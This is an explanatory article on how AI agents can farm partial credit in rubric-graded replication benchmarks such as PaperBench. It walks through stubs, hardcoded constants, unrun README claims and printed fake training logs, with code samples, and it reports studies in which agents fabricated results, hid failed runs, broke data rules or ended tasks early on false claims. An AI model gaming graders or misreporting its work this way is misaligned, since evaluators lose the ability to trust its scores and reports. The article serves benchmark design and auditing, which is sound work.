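# Partial credit for work not done: stubs, hardcoded numbers and unrun results in rubric-graded agent tasks

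## What does a fine-grained rubric pay for, and when is collecting its credit a form of gaming?

An AI agent is a language model that can use a computer to write files, run commands, read the output and choose its next step. Researchers now test agents on tasks that take hours or days. A common one is replication, in which the agent gets a published research paper and has to rebuild its experiments. Such work is hard to grade because the submission is a folder of code, logs and tables, no single automatic test can determine whether it is right, and most attempts are incomplete. Many evaluators therefore use a rubric, which is a weighted list or tree of requirements, and give credit for each requirement that the submission meets. An item is a requirement at the bottom of the rubric that passes or fails on its own. The judge that grades each item is usually a language model or an agent built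 on one.

A fine-grained rubric counts small items mostly so that unfinished work can still earn some credit. This also lets an agent earn credit for work it didn't do. A submission can contain a stub, which is code with the right names and structure but a body that is missing, trivial or a placeholder. It can also contain a hardcoded result, a typed-in number presented as computed, or an unrun claim, a statement in a log or a README (the text file that describes a code folder) that an experiment ran when it did not. Whether any of these counts as gaming depends on what the credit was for.

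### The rubric tree in PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark built from 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives a paper and a short addendum of clarifications and must write the replication from scratch, without looking at the original authors' code. It submits a code repository with a script, reproduce.sh, meant to run everything. The graders copy the repository to a clean machine and run the script there (a fresh rerun) before the judge applies the rubric.

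The rubrics are long. Together they hold 8,316 items, from 69 for the paper with the fewest to 1,963 for the paper with the most. Starace and colleagues wrote each one with an original author of the paper, over several weeks, and kept dividing requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check one in under 15 minutes. A Code Development item passes if correct code appears to exist, an Execution item if the code ran, and a Result Match item if the outcome agrees with the paper. Adding up the per-paper counts in their appendix gives 3,674 Code Development items, 4,076 Execution items and only 566 Result Match items. So the results, which are what a replication is for, make up about 7% of the list. (Their share of the score can differ, because items carry different weights.)

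Scoring runs from the bottom up. Each item scores 1 or 0, and every node above takes the weighted average of its children:

S(v) = Σ w(c) · S(c) / Σ w(c)

Both sums run over the children c of node v, and w(c) is the weight the rubric's writers gave c. The score at the top of the tree is the submission's Replication Score. Because every step is an average, multiplying the shares along the path from the top down to an item gives that item's share of the final score. If an item has a fifth of the weight under its parent, and the parent has half the weight under the top node, the item is worth 10%. The final score is therefore a weighted sum of passes. This is called additive scoring, because no item's credit depends on another's.

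Starace and colleagues note that the weights express how important a requirement is relative to its siblings, not necessarily how hard it is to implement. An item that takes an afternoon of debugging can therefore earn the same credit as one that takes ten lines. A failed item loses only its own share of the score, so a stub that the judge rejects scores the same as an empty file. The paper describes zeroing a whole submission for one offence, the use of blacklisted sources such as the authors' own repository. The graders found this in 10 of 646 runs.

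### Why pay for unfinished work

Starace and colleagues write that a rubric could consist only of Result Match items, since matching a paper's results is by definition replicating it. They added Code Development and Execution items so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. The best agent in their main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall, with 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. No other agent in that set-up did better on Result Match, so a results-only rubric would have scored every agent below 1%. On a three-paper subset, the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs earned only 8.9% of the Result Match credit, compared with 72.4% of the Code Development credit.

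A rubric made only of Code Development items would have the opposite fault, because nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it. The paper gives this as its reason for also checking execution and results.

Those scores come from outdated models, but sparse success is still a problem. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, gave newer agents raw data from tissue samples and asked them to recover a specific biological conclusion. Of 792 runs that they examined closely, 47 (5.9%) passed the check on the final answer. They also had language models score the runs against a rubric of key decisions along the way, and 725 of the 770 runs with a full set of scores (94.2%) earned some credit. The rubric therefore provides far more information than the final check for comparing two failing agents or giving a learning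 agent some signal.

The rubric score is harder to interpret. Runs that failed the final check still averaged 45.8% on the rubric, compared with 72.2% for runs that passed. The correlation between the two measures was 0.24, which is low partly because so few runs passed. A randomly chosen passing run outscored a randomly chosen failing run about 79% of the time, which is a fairer measure of how the two are related. Diks and colleagues conclude that the rubric is useful for diagnosis but can't replace the final check, and they leave it out of the benchmark score.

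Other recent benchmarks report partial credit and completion separately. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which extends paper replication to other sciences, does this and counts only evidence that a clean replay of the submission has regenerated. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a physics benchmark, scores each case on twenty pass-or-fail items worth half a point each. It separately grades whether the agent resolved the research question, and no total of half points is enough to earn that grade. PaperBench's headline score is not paired with a measure of completion, so a score of 40% could mean that two fifths of a paper was fully replicated or that all of it was started and none finished.

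The task instructions in PaperBench tell the agent not to worry about failing to reproduce some parts of a paper, because "you will be assigned partial credit", weighted by importance to the paper's main contributions. They also ask for a README that describes what the agent achieved. Both are sensible, since partial credit lets an agent with twelve hours choose its priorities and the README ought to help whoever reads the code. But Starace and colleagues found that most models ended the task early in the basic set-up, and usually justified this by claiming that they had been instructed to complete a partial reproduction, which the instructions do not say. The passage about partial credit may have prompted this claim, but the paper does not test that.

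### Farmed credit

Partial-credit farming is receiving credit for a rubric item without doing the work, because the submission makes the work look done. Credit for a passed item is farmed if the agent did not do the work the item describes and the judge would have failed the item had the omission been in plain view.

Whether this counts as gaming does not depend on the agent's intention. Suppose one agent writes an empty training loop, forgets about it, and reports the model as trained, while another leaves the loop empty on purpose because time is running out and makes the same report. The two folders may be identical, and the two scores are wrong by the same amount. A grader has only the files and perhaps a transcript, and it is hard to infer motives from them. Whether a model meant to deceive is worth asking when assessing the model, but the answer does not change how far the score can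 be trusted.

Although the definition of farming leaves out intent, it does not cover honest mistakes, because farming requires the work to be absent. Suppose an agent implements a loss function in full but gets a sign wrong, and the judge misses the error and gives credit. This is a false pass (the judge's decision that an item is met when it is not), but it is not farming, since the agent did the work, though badly. The line is blurred in some cases, such as when an agent replaces a difficult component with a much simpler one and keeps the original name. It seems best then to ask whether the simpler component is an attempt at the requirement or only a placeholder.

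Honest bad work is common enough that distinguishing it from gaming matters. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 100 machine-learning papers. The most frequent error, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A definition of gaming that included all of those runs would mostly measure carelessness.

Farming is one kind of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking also includes acts unrelated to partial credit, such as copying from a benchmark's answer key found online. Starace and colleagues discuss it as specification gaming. They write that they designed their items to avoid false passes but cannot rule out loopholes, because there are so many items and the work is so complex. They leave it to others to study how able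 and how inclined agents are to exploit such loopholes for higher scores.

### Hard cases

Submitting a stub is not farming if it is labelled as a stub where the judge will read the label. The submission has not made the work look done, and if the judge passes the item anyway, the mistake is the judge's. But when a submission is too long to fit in the judge's input, PaperBench's judge sees only the ten files that it ranks as most relevant. If the label is in another file, the code still looks finished to the judge.

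Admitting in the README that a run was skipped is honest, and the Execution item for that run should fail. How much credit the admission gets depends on the scoring. Salunkhe and colleagues use a language-model auditor that scores what each run achieved from 0 to 10, then lowers the score for any breach of integrity. An honest non-attempt gets 1, and a run that was clearly under way when it ran out of resources gets 3. A run reported as successful gets 0 if its measured value is blank, a placeholder or marked as not run. The auditor's prompt also includes the warning "Do not inflate an honest shortfall into a cheat flag". PaperBench gives no credit for the admission, because none of its item types rewards an accurate README, and it deducts nothing for a false claim that the judge detects.

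A small trial run is not by itself evidence of gaming. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) instructs the model that writes its rubrics to reward a faithful scaled-down version, since few replications have the original computing budget. A trial run reported as such can earn full credit there. By contrast, one of PaperBench's sample items requires the evaluation to have been run on every model, dataset and fine-tuning configuration in a certain table of the paper being replicated, so a run on one configuration does not meet it. If the log or README presents that run as the complete set and the item passes, the agent has gamed the rubric.

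A baseline number copied from the paper, with attribution, is harder to judge. Many papers claim that a new method beats an old one, and an agent may run the new method and take the old one's figure from the published table. The rules of Salunkhe and colleagues allow a released set of results to stand in for the baseline, provided that the agent ran the new method itself. But they also require the auditor to flag a copied baseline number, because copying gives the new method an unearned win. Attribution helps resolve this conflict. Without it, the copied figure is a hardcoded result. An agent that names its source has hidden nothing and isn't gaming the rubric, but it hasn't run the baseline, so any item that asks for that run should fail.

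Salunkhe and colleagues apply the same principle to result files that a paper's authors released. An agent that reads its headline number from such a file can score at most 4, for a weak attempt, if it discloses the source. If it presents the number as its own measurement, that is fabrication and it scores 0.

An agent that collects Code Development credit for correct code it never ran is not gaming the rubric, because those items ask only for correct code. This is the easiest case to misjudge, since the agent seems to have avoided the real work and can still score well on a rubric that gives code items a lot of weight. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only those items. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on it, against 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same agent set-up. Someone who thinks untested code should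 earn less credit is objecting to the rubric's weights, not to anything the agent did. The agent would be gaming the rubric if its README reported results from the unrun code and an Execution or Result Match item passed because of that report.

### An invented example with twelve items

In a hypothetical example, a paper has two experiments and a rubric of 12 equally weighted items: 3 Code Development, 2 Execution and 1 Result Match for each experiment. An agent submits stubs for both experiments, with a README and some output files to match. The judge wrongly passes each Code Development item with probability 0.5, each Execution item with probability 0.2 and each Result Match item with probability 0.1, independently of the others. These probabilities are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic, not measurements.

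| Item type | Items | Assumed chance of a false pass | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Execution | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Result Match | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All | 12 | | 4.0 |

Under additive scoring, the stub submission earns an average of 4 items out of 12, or 33%, and three quarters of that credit comes from the code items. If the judge's errors were correlated instead of independent, only the spread around this average would change.

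An agent that honestly finishes one experiment and leaves the other untouched passes 6 items and scores 50%. So does an agent that writes all the code correctly but runs nothing. Both have earned their credit, but only the first has replicated a result, and the score alone doesn't show that difference. The stub submission scores lower on average, although with independent errors it would reach 50% or more by luck about one time in six.

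On these numbers, an agent that can do honest work scores higher by doing it than by faking everything. Faking is more tempting once the agent has finished one of the two experiments. Stubs for the other add an expected 2 items, which raises its expected score from 50% to 67%, and the agent keeps its 50% even if the judge rejects every stub.

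## Which items can a stub, a hardcoded number, a README claim or an invented log collect?

Faked work earns credit only if the judge misses it, and the judge can notice only what is in the files it reads. In PaperBench those files differ by item type. Starace and colleagues list them as follows:

| File | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | yes | yes | yes |
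| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| reproduce.sh | yes | yes | yes |
| reproduce.log, the log of the fresh rerun | no | yes | yes |
| Files the script wrote during the rerun | no | no | yes |

The judge's instructions are to be strict and to treat anything missing as a failure, but they don't cover how to weigh a README statement against the code or the log. The judge sees the README for all three types of item, so a false statement there could sway any verdict. It never sees the source code and the results files together, so when it decides whether a result matches the paper, it doesn't have the code behind that result. It can compare a program with the program's own numbers only if the program also printed them to the log.

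### Stubs

Suppose a paper reports F1 scores, a standard measure of how well a model classifies, and one item requires code that computes them. An agent could submit this:

```python
def f1_score(predictions, labels):
    """Compute the F1 score as in the paper."""
    return 0.0
```

A stub has the right name, arguments and description but lacks the computation. Code Development items are the most vulnerable to stubs, because they are graded on whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation. A judge that reads the function to its last line should notice the stub, but a stub in a different file is harder to catch. A training function can load the data, build the model and call `update_weights(model)` in the right place, while the body of `update_weights`, defined elsewhere, is empty. If the file that defines it is not among the ten that the judge selects from a long submission,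 the training code looks finished.

Running the code would often reveal a stub. The function above, for example, would report an F1 score of zero for every model. But the judge sees neither the log nor the results files when it grades a Code Development item, so a submission can fail its Result Match items because of the zeros and still pass the code item. This arrangement makes some sense, because a log full of errors could bias the judge against correct code that reproduce.sh fails to run properly.

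Stubs can also get credit on Execution items. An empty training loop finishes without an error, and the script can then print that training is complete. The judge has both the code and the log, so it can check whether any training took place.

A stub usually can't satisfy a Result Match item, except one that requires only that method A beat method B. Under the task instructions, graders look for the paper's general trends and allow a reasonable margin of error, and a placeholder that returns random numbers gets the order of two methods right about half the time. Random numbers are much less likely to satisfy an item like PaperBench's own sample, which requires the same effect in every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning method.

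### Hardcoded results and the fresh rerun

The fresh rerun is PaperBench's main defence against typed-in numbers. Starace and colleagues write that it lets graders distinguish the outputs of a replication from results that the agent hardcoded during its attempt. It works like this:

1. The agent commits its files to a repository, and the graders delete anything it left uncommitted.
2. The graders copy the repository to a new virtual machine with a graphics processor.
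3. They run reproduce.sh there, for up to 12 hours in the published experiments. The script writes its results files, and the run leaves a log.
4. For a Result Match item, the judge receives a data file, such as a CSV or JSON table, only if its last-modified time is later than the moment the script started.

An agent that types a table of accuracies into results.csv and commits it gains nothing from that file, because the judge doesn't receive files with timestamps that old. If the script writes no new results, the item should fail.

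The rerun does not by itself separate a computed number from a printed constant. Starace and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the design, and the toy example in their task instructions is enough to show it. The imaginary paper in that example counts the letter r in "strawberry" and finds three. A sample submission contains a short program, count.py, which does the counting in one line and writes the answer to output.csv:

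```python
r_count = args.word.lower().count('r')
```

An agent could replace that line with this one:

```python
r_count = 3
```

On the clean machine both versions write the same output.csv, and both files are newer than the start of the script. The reproduce.sh is the same and so is the log. A judge grading the Result Match item would therefore receive the same evidence in both cases, and making the judge more capable would not help. The rerun establishes that the submitted script wrote the file during the rerun. It doesn't establish how the script arrived at the number. A Python program that copies an old table into a new file would get past the timestamp check in the same way. (If the constant or the copying command is in reproduce.sh itself, the judge can read it there.)

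The hardcoded constant is obvious in the source code, which the judge has when grading the other two item types. In the toy example, the items for writing and running a counting program should therefore fail, while the result item passes. Hardcoding then earns credit for one item out of three, the one that looks most like replication.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, explains why simpler checks have a hard time catching this kind of fabrication. A rubric for the final write-up can't catch a number that no run produced, because the number satisfies the rubric by construction, and a check that code exists can't catch it because the repository may be entirely plausible. PaperBench uses better evidence than either check but splits it between item types. Its Execution items come closest to combining that evidence, provided the script prints its numbers.

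A grader could also change the input. The toy program accepts any word, so running it on "blueberry" should give 2, but the hardcoded version would still give 3. For a machine-learning experiment, a grader could change the random seed or remove part of the test data and see whether the result changes. PaperBench includes no such test. This test would still miss a real computation of the wrong quantity, such as accuracy on an easier dataset reported under the name of the harder one. In the audit by Salunkhe and colleagues, a substitute measurement that the agent reports as the target scores 0.

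*PAPERBENCHX* narrows the gap by requiring the steps behind a number. Before the replay, the graders remove old outputs and restore only the submitted package. They run it without outbound network access, so the script can't download finished results. For any reported quantity, the evaluator needs both the raw output and the analysis that derives the quantity from it. A typed-in constant has no raw output behind it, so the agent would have to fake that as well. The developers also checked whether the graders rejected deliberately corrupted submissions, including some that reused one experiment's output for another.

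### Claims in the README

An unrun claim can be a single sentence, such as "We trained all three models with five random seeds, and the results match the paper's main table." Such a claim is easy to write, and the judge can see it when grading every item, but on its own it is weak evidence for any of them. A Code Development item requires code, and the other two types depend on what happened when the graders ran the script.

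A README claim helps a submission more when it explains why work is missing. Suppose the README says that full training takes 40 hours, so reproduce.sh loads saved results from an earlier run. An Execution item should fail whether or not this explanation is true, because the item covers what happened during the rerun and the log shows no training. A judge that believes the explanation might pass the item anyway.

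PaperBench asks the agent to document the "expected outcomes" of running its script, which makes the judge's job harder. A number in the README may be an honest forecast, perhaps taken from the paper being replicated. If the README labels the number as expected, the agent has claimed no result, but the judge might still count it as one. The timestamp check would not prevent this, because PaperBench describes it for data files and accepts documentation without mentioning such a check. Under the rules as described, the judge would see a table of results typed into the README when grading a Result Match item, but would not see the same table in an old CSV file.

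The log and the results files expose claims about runs that never happened, and the judge has the log for both item types where such claims matter, Execution and Result Match. A submission without reproduce.sh scores zero on all of these items, so a README attached to a folder of code can't earn any of that credit. However, the rule requires only that the script exist, so a script that just prints a sentence meets it, and credit then depends on the judge. *PAPERBENCHX* allows the agent's report to help the evaluator find or interpret evidence but not to replace it, which is a sensible rule to include in any judge's instructions.

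### Invented logs

An agent can invent a training log and commit it. In PaperBench this helps little, because the graders produce reproduce.log in their own run. However, the judge can read Markdown and JSON files when grading Code Development and Execution items, so an invented log in either format could reach it as supporting material.

It is more effective to have the script print the log during the rerun:

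```python
for epoch in range(1, 51):
    print(f"epoch {epoch}: loss {2 / epoch:.3f}")
```

This prints fifty lines in which the loss, a model's error during training, falls from 2.000 to 0.040, though there is no model and no data. The lines go into the graders' log, where they have the same status as real ones.

An invented log most naturally targets Execution items, which test whether something ran. The judge can expose the fake log by finding the code that prints the loss and checking where the value comes from. For a Result Match item, the judge has the log but not the code, so an invented final accuracy is as hard to detect as a hardcoded number in a results file.

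Other evidence of a run can help, since real training takes time, reads data and usually leaves a saved model. *PAPERBENCHX* records the timing and exit status of each replay independently of the agent's report. Its evaluator also checks for logs from the simulation software, which are presumably harder to fake than a column of losses. Running time alone is a poor test. The scripts that agents wrote for PaperBench ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, so a rule against short runs would have flagged much honest but unambitious work.

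A log can also contain a false line that nobody invented. The reproduce.sh in PaperBench's toy example ends with a separate command that prints a message saying the count has been saved to output.csv. Unless the script is set to stop at errors, that message would appear even if the counting program had crashed. Many ordinary scripts behave this way, so judges have reason to treat a success message as weak evidence, whoever wrote it.

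*Into the Unknown* (2026) asks agents to write a follow-up to a recent scientific paper and requires records such as a training log for each random seed. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of 135 submissions, but the graders reported hardcoded results in only two. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes the benchmark's integrity check, which includes tracing reported values to recorded outputs and comparing the described method with the code. When the records are missing, a grader can't trace the values, and so has good reason to withhold credit but little basis for accusing the agent of making them up.

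### The 2025 scores by item type

If fakes are easiest to pass off as code and hardest to pass off as results, farming partial credit should produce high Code Development scores and low scores elsewhere. PaperBench's 2025 results fit this pattern. The skew toward Code Development is greatest for o1 with IterativeAgent, a set-up that prevents the model from ending the task early and prompts it to take one step at a time.

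| Attempt | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, basic set-up | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

With IterativeAgent, o1's code score more than doubled, while its Execution score barely moved. An agent that filled the extra hours with stubs would produce this pattern. So would an honest agent that writes a lot of code but doesn't succeed at integrating, testing and running it, which is how Starace and colleagues interpret their results.

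The human scores fall in the same order, though the PhDs presumably weren't submitting stubs. Scores should fall somewhat even in an honest attempt, because a result depends on many pieces of code all working. Suppose an experiment depends on ten pieces of code, each with an independent 0.9 probability of being right. The code items would score 90% on average, but all ten pieces would be right in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of such experiments. Time limits further lower the scores for later stages, since people and agents both write code before they run it.

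The scores limit how much credit certain kinds of farming can have earned, because farmed credit can't exceed the total the judge gave for that type of item. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored zero on Result Match items, so any results it hardcoded earned no credit. Invented logs can account for at most the 4.5% it scored on Execution. The 43.3% on Code Development sets a much looser limit, and these scores don't show how much of it came from stubs.

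### PaperBench Code-Dev

Grading only the code items, without a rerun, removes the need for a GPU and cuts the cost of grading one submission from about $66 to $10. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, almost exactly its score on the same item type in the full benchmark. This match is expected if the rerun does not affect how code items are graded.

Code-Dev scores only code, so it has no separate item for a hardcoded result or an invented log to satisfy. A stub is no easier to pass off than before, because the judge sees the same source code, but it counts for more of the score. In the invented twelve-item example, the stub submission's expected score was 33% across all item types. On the six code items alone, it would be 50% with the same judge errors.

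Starace and colleagues call Code-Dev a noisy preliminary indication of performance on the full benchmark. For o1 the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, which means that one accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. Their fitted line is

PB = 0.45 · PBCD + 0.05

where PB is the full score and PBCD the Code-Dev score, both as fractions. A submission that is 10 points better on Code-Dev is thus about 4.5 points better on the full benchmark, on average and with a lot of scatter. The weak correlation is no sign of farming, because honest code that fails to run would weaken it too. But it does mean that a high Code-Dev score is poor evidence of a replicated result.

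### Scores of 2026 models

PaperBench scores have risen a great deal since then. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5, 80.3 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 64.8 for the older Qwen3.7-Max. These are a developer's own figures, and they aren't broken down by item type. The row is labelled only "PaperBench", so the scores could be for the full benchmark or for Code-Dev.

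The 2025 figures give a rough idea of how much of the full score code can supply. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 24.4% overall and 43.3% on code, so the code items can't account for much more than 24.4/43.3, or 56%, of the weight. The best human attempts scored 41.4% overall and 72.4% on code, which gives 57%. These figures are approximate because the weights vary from paper to paper. A submission with perfect code would then need more than four fifths of the remaining credit to reach 93% on the full benchmark, but on Code-Dev it could reach 93% even if no program had been run.

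Newer benchmarks in other sciences report separate scores for parts of the work, although their categories differ from PaperBench's. *PRBench* (2026), which uses physics papers, found that agents were strong at understanding methods but much weaker at writing correct code and reproducing the data. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent completed any task end to end.

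*PAPERBENCHX* tested newer models and reported average scores across ten agent configurations of 62.7% for modelling, 61.8% for execution and 42.9% for validation, the stage that tests whether the outputs support the paper's claim. Scores now drop at validation rather than execution. In one task, a simulation of a component that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6-Astra received full credit for execution but 41.9% for validation. The replay regenerated all the required outputs, but one of the coupling values was only 0.0474, a number that an agent inventing its results would be unlikely to choose.

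## How often do agents submit such work, and does it raise their scores?

An awkward number like 0.0474 suggests that an agent ran its code, but finding out how often agents fake results requires auditing many submissions. An audit can measure the share of runs that contain faked work and the score gain from the fakes. The score gain is harder to measure because it depends on what the same run would have scored without the fake.

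### Hardcoded statistics in 48 social-science papers

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested whether agents could reproduce the tables in 48 economics and political-science papers without seeing the original code or results. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates checks of published social science, had already classified all 48 papers as fully reproducible. The pipeline has four steps:

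1. A language model extracts a description of the methods from the paper, leaving out the results. Another call to a model copies the results tables, and the pipeline blanks their numbers to make templates.
2. The agent receives the methods, the blank templates and the original data. It writes and runs a Python script for each table.
3. A program compares each number the agent produced with the published one.
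4. For results that differ, a model compares the agent's code with the original code to find the cause.

In step 3, the program compares the numbers cell by cell, so no judge has to decide whether the work looks finished. A number with the right sign gets an A if it is within 2% of the original, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. A larger error or a wrong sign gets an E, and a missing number gets an F. The program averages the cell grades within each table, then the table grades within each paper.

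Kohler and colleagues ran seven combinations of model and agent software on the papers. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in an open-source agent called OpenCode, got the sign right for over 90% of the regression coefficients it produced.

In a separate hardcoding audit, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, read all of each run's Python scripts along with the methods description and the templates. It looked for numbers typed into the code that the script output as statistical results without computing them from the data. It classed 42 of the 335 runs (12.5%) as not clean. The auditor also had a category for missing or incomplete scripts, so some of the 42 may not have been flagged for hardcoding. It may also have been too strict, since Kohler and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini flagged too many cases in a different review, where it looked for agents that had opened forbidden files.

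Runs with hardcoding did not get higher grades on average. Their mean grade was 2.55, between a C and a D, compared with 3.03, about a C, for clean runs. Kohler and colleagues warn that the comparison is descriptive and doesn't establish whether hardcoding affected individual outcomes.

The warning matters because hardcoding may be most common on papers where the agent is already stuck. Suppose an agent can compute only half the cells in a table, all at grade C, and leaves the rest blank. If a C is worth 3 points, an E 1 and an F 0, as the reported averages suggest, the table scores 1.5. If the agent fills the blanks with guesses that all get an E, the score rises to 2.0, which is still well below the average for clean runs. A direct test would be to grade each flagged run twice, once as submitted and once with the hardcoded cells blanked.

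The design also removed the kind of hardcoding that would raise scores the most, because an agent that has never seen a coefficient is unlikely to guess it to within 20%. In preliminary versions, agents could see the published results, and Kohler and colleagues write that the agents often copied them directly. For the final version, the researchers hid the results, inspected runs with suspicious file access and reran those where they found leaks. Agents may still have been able to copy some correct numbers, since the extraction instructions allow sample sizes in the methods description and many tables report the number of observations.

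PaperBench gives the agent the whole paper, including its results, so an agent can hardcode the exact number that a Result Match item requires. The lower grades of hardcoded runs in the social-science study are therefore not evidence that hardcoding wouldn't raise scores in PaperBench.

### Fabricated results in MLR-Bench

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher frequency. Its abstract puts fabricated or invalid experimental results at 80% of cases, which is 8 tasks out of 10. The benchmark has 201 open-ended research tasks drawn from workshops at machine-learning conferences, but the researchers hand-picked ten of them to test the experimental stage. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

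The judge was a pair of language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with access to the agent's code and execution logs. It found that the reported results in eight of the ten tasks came from synthesized or placeholder data instead of a real experiment. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 49% to 94%, even if the judge made no mistakes and the tasks were typical.

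Chen and colleagues also had human annotators check papers by two research agents on the same ten tasks. Language models first looked for four kinds of factual error, and the annotators then verified the evidence. For both agents, they found faked experimental results in more than half the tasks. They also found, in more than half the tasks, descriptions of methods that the agent had not implemented, such as a claim to use reinforcement learning when the code did not. Because the annotators started from the models' findings, they could reject false alarms but were less likely to notice fakes that the models had missed.

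In one case that Chen and colleagues traced through the execution logs, the agent failed to run its experiment and then generated simulated results. They found that this often happened after a runtime error or a missing software dependency. The agent did not report the failure, and the behaviour persisted even when it was explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

The 80% from MLR-Bench and the 12.5% from the social-science study come from different conditions and rest on different definitions. The models in the social-science study were about a year newer, and its agents had real data and a method known to work. The agents in MLR-Bench were testing model-generated ideas that may not have been feasible. If a script generates random data and computes an average from it, the hardcoding audit could class the script as clean because the average is not a numeric literal. Under MLR-Bench's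 definition, the same script would count as fabrication if the agent reported the average as an experimental result.

MLR-Bench measures how often agents fabricate results but does not compare the scores of fabricated and honest work. However, its scores show how additive scoring could reward fabricated papers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the idea and the writing and Claude Code ran the experiments, the papers averaged 7.75 out of 10 for clarity, 7.10 for novelty, 5.50 for significance and 4.05 for soundness. A plain average of the four is 6.1, just above the benchmark's acceptance threshold of 6. But the judge also gave each paper an overall score, which it did not have to calculate from the other four, and those averaged 4.70. Good presentation raises a score less when the judge can mark down the whole paper for unsound results than when the score is a weighted sum.

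### Rare violations with the highest scores

Some forms of gaming are uncommon but raise scores a lot. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. The agents could train on one file and check their progress on another. The graders then reran each agent's program and scored it on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one.

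In the main experiment, 10 of 312 runs (3.2%) broke the task's data rules. Five trained on the labelled evaluation file, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to score. The seven highest-scoring runs in the experiment were all among these ten. The best of them scored 0.8293, while the best run that obeyed the rules scored 0.7695. In a further 156 runs on a larger model, 8 broke the rules.

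These violations are not stubs, hardcoded results or results reported without a run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked every delivered program for the two kinds of violation and read each hit, but they did not audit the agents' reports for false statements. A false statement would have gained an agent little, since the score came entirely from rerunning the program. Two runs on the larger model delivered the starting code unchanged and kept its score. Four others delivered code that failed when the graders ran it, and these counted as failed attempts.

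In this task, the programs that broke the rules by training on the evaluation file probably did predict better, because the file gave them additional labelled flights from the same year as the hidden test. But one rule-breaking run scored 0.7116, slightly below the starting code's 0.7148.

Runs that break the rules are rare, but they can change which agent looks best. Among compliant runs, the agent pi had the highest average score, using the model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. If rule-breaking runs are included, another agent, Hermes, averages slightly higher on the same model, 0.7459 to 0.7455. That gap is far smaller than the variation between identical runs, so neither ranking means much. Rule-breaking runs affect the best score much more than the average, and anyone who runs an agent several times and keeps the highest-scoring result is more likely to keep one that broke the rules.

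METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, found a similar pattern in OpenAI's o3. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite its finding that o3 reward hacked in 7 of 164 attempts (4.3%) on one set of tasks. METR reported that counting those attempts as successes would have put o3's score well beyond expert performance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also cite *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to improve published machine-learning baselines and reports specification gaming rates of up to 47.9% for one family of agents. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks and agents produced them.

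### False claims and impossible tasks in developers' tests

AI developers test for some of this behaviour before they release a model. The test most similar to reporting results from code that was never run asks a model to do something that needs a tool it doesn't have, and checks whether it admits this. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models frequently invented tool calls and results, as if they had run a shell or database. Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 74.0% of these prompts, and Mythos Preview on 15.2%.

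These rates are high partly because every prompt in the test is designed to elicit the failure. In a replication task, the agent normally has a working shell and can run its code, so it should be less likely to invent results. But long tasks also contain steps that an agent can't carry out, such as downloading a dataset that no longer exists, and the test is more relevant to those.

Impossible tasks work in a similar way. If a task has no honest solution, anything that passes as a solution is a hack, so testers can count hacks without having to judge the quality of the work. The same summary's *Section 4a* gives rates for impossible coding problems, and its page on *Reward Hacking* gives them for impossible tasks in a graphical computer interface. Anthropic ran both tests with and without a prompt that discouraged hacking:

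| Model and test | Hack rate, ordinary prompt | Hack rate, anti-hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every condition, but it still hacked on more than a third of the impossible coding problems when no prompt discouraged hacking. These figures cover any kind of hack, and special-casing the tests is different from submitting a log of a run that never happened. The *Reward Hacking* page lists fabricated input data and citations of unconsulted sources among the behaviours observed, but gives no rate for either.

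OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports improvements in the company's latest flagship. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a ratio between two models across many kinds of behaviour, so it can't be used to work out how often either one falsely claims to have finished a task.

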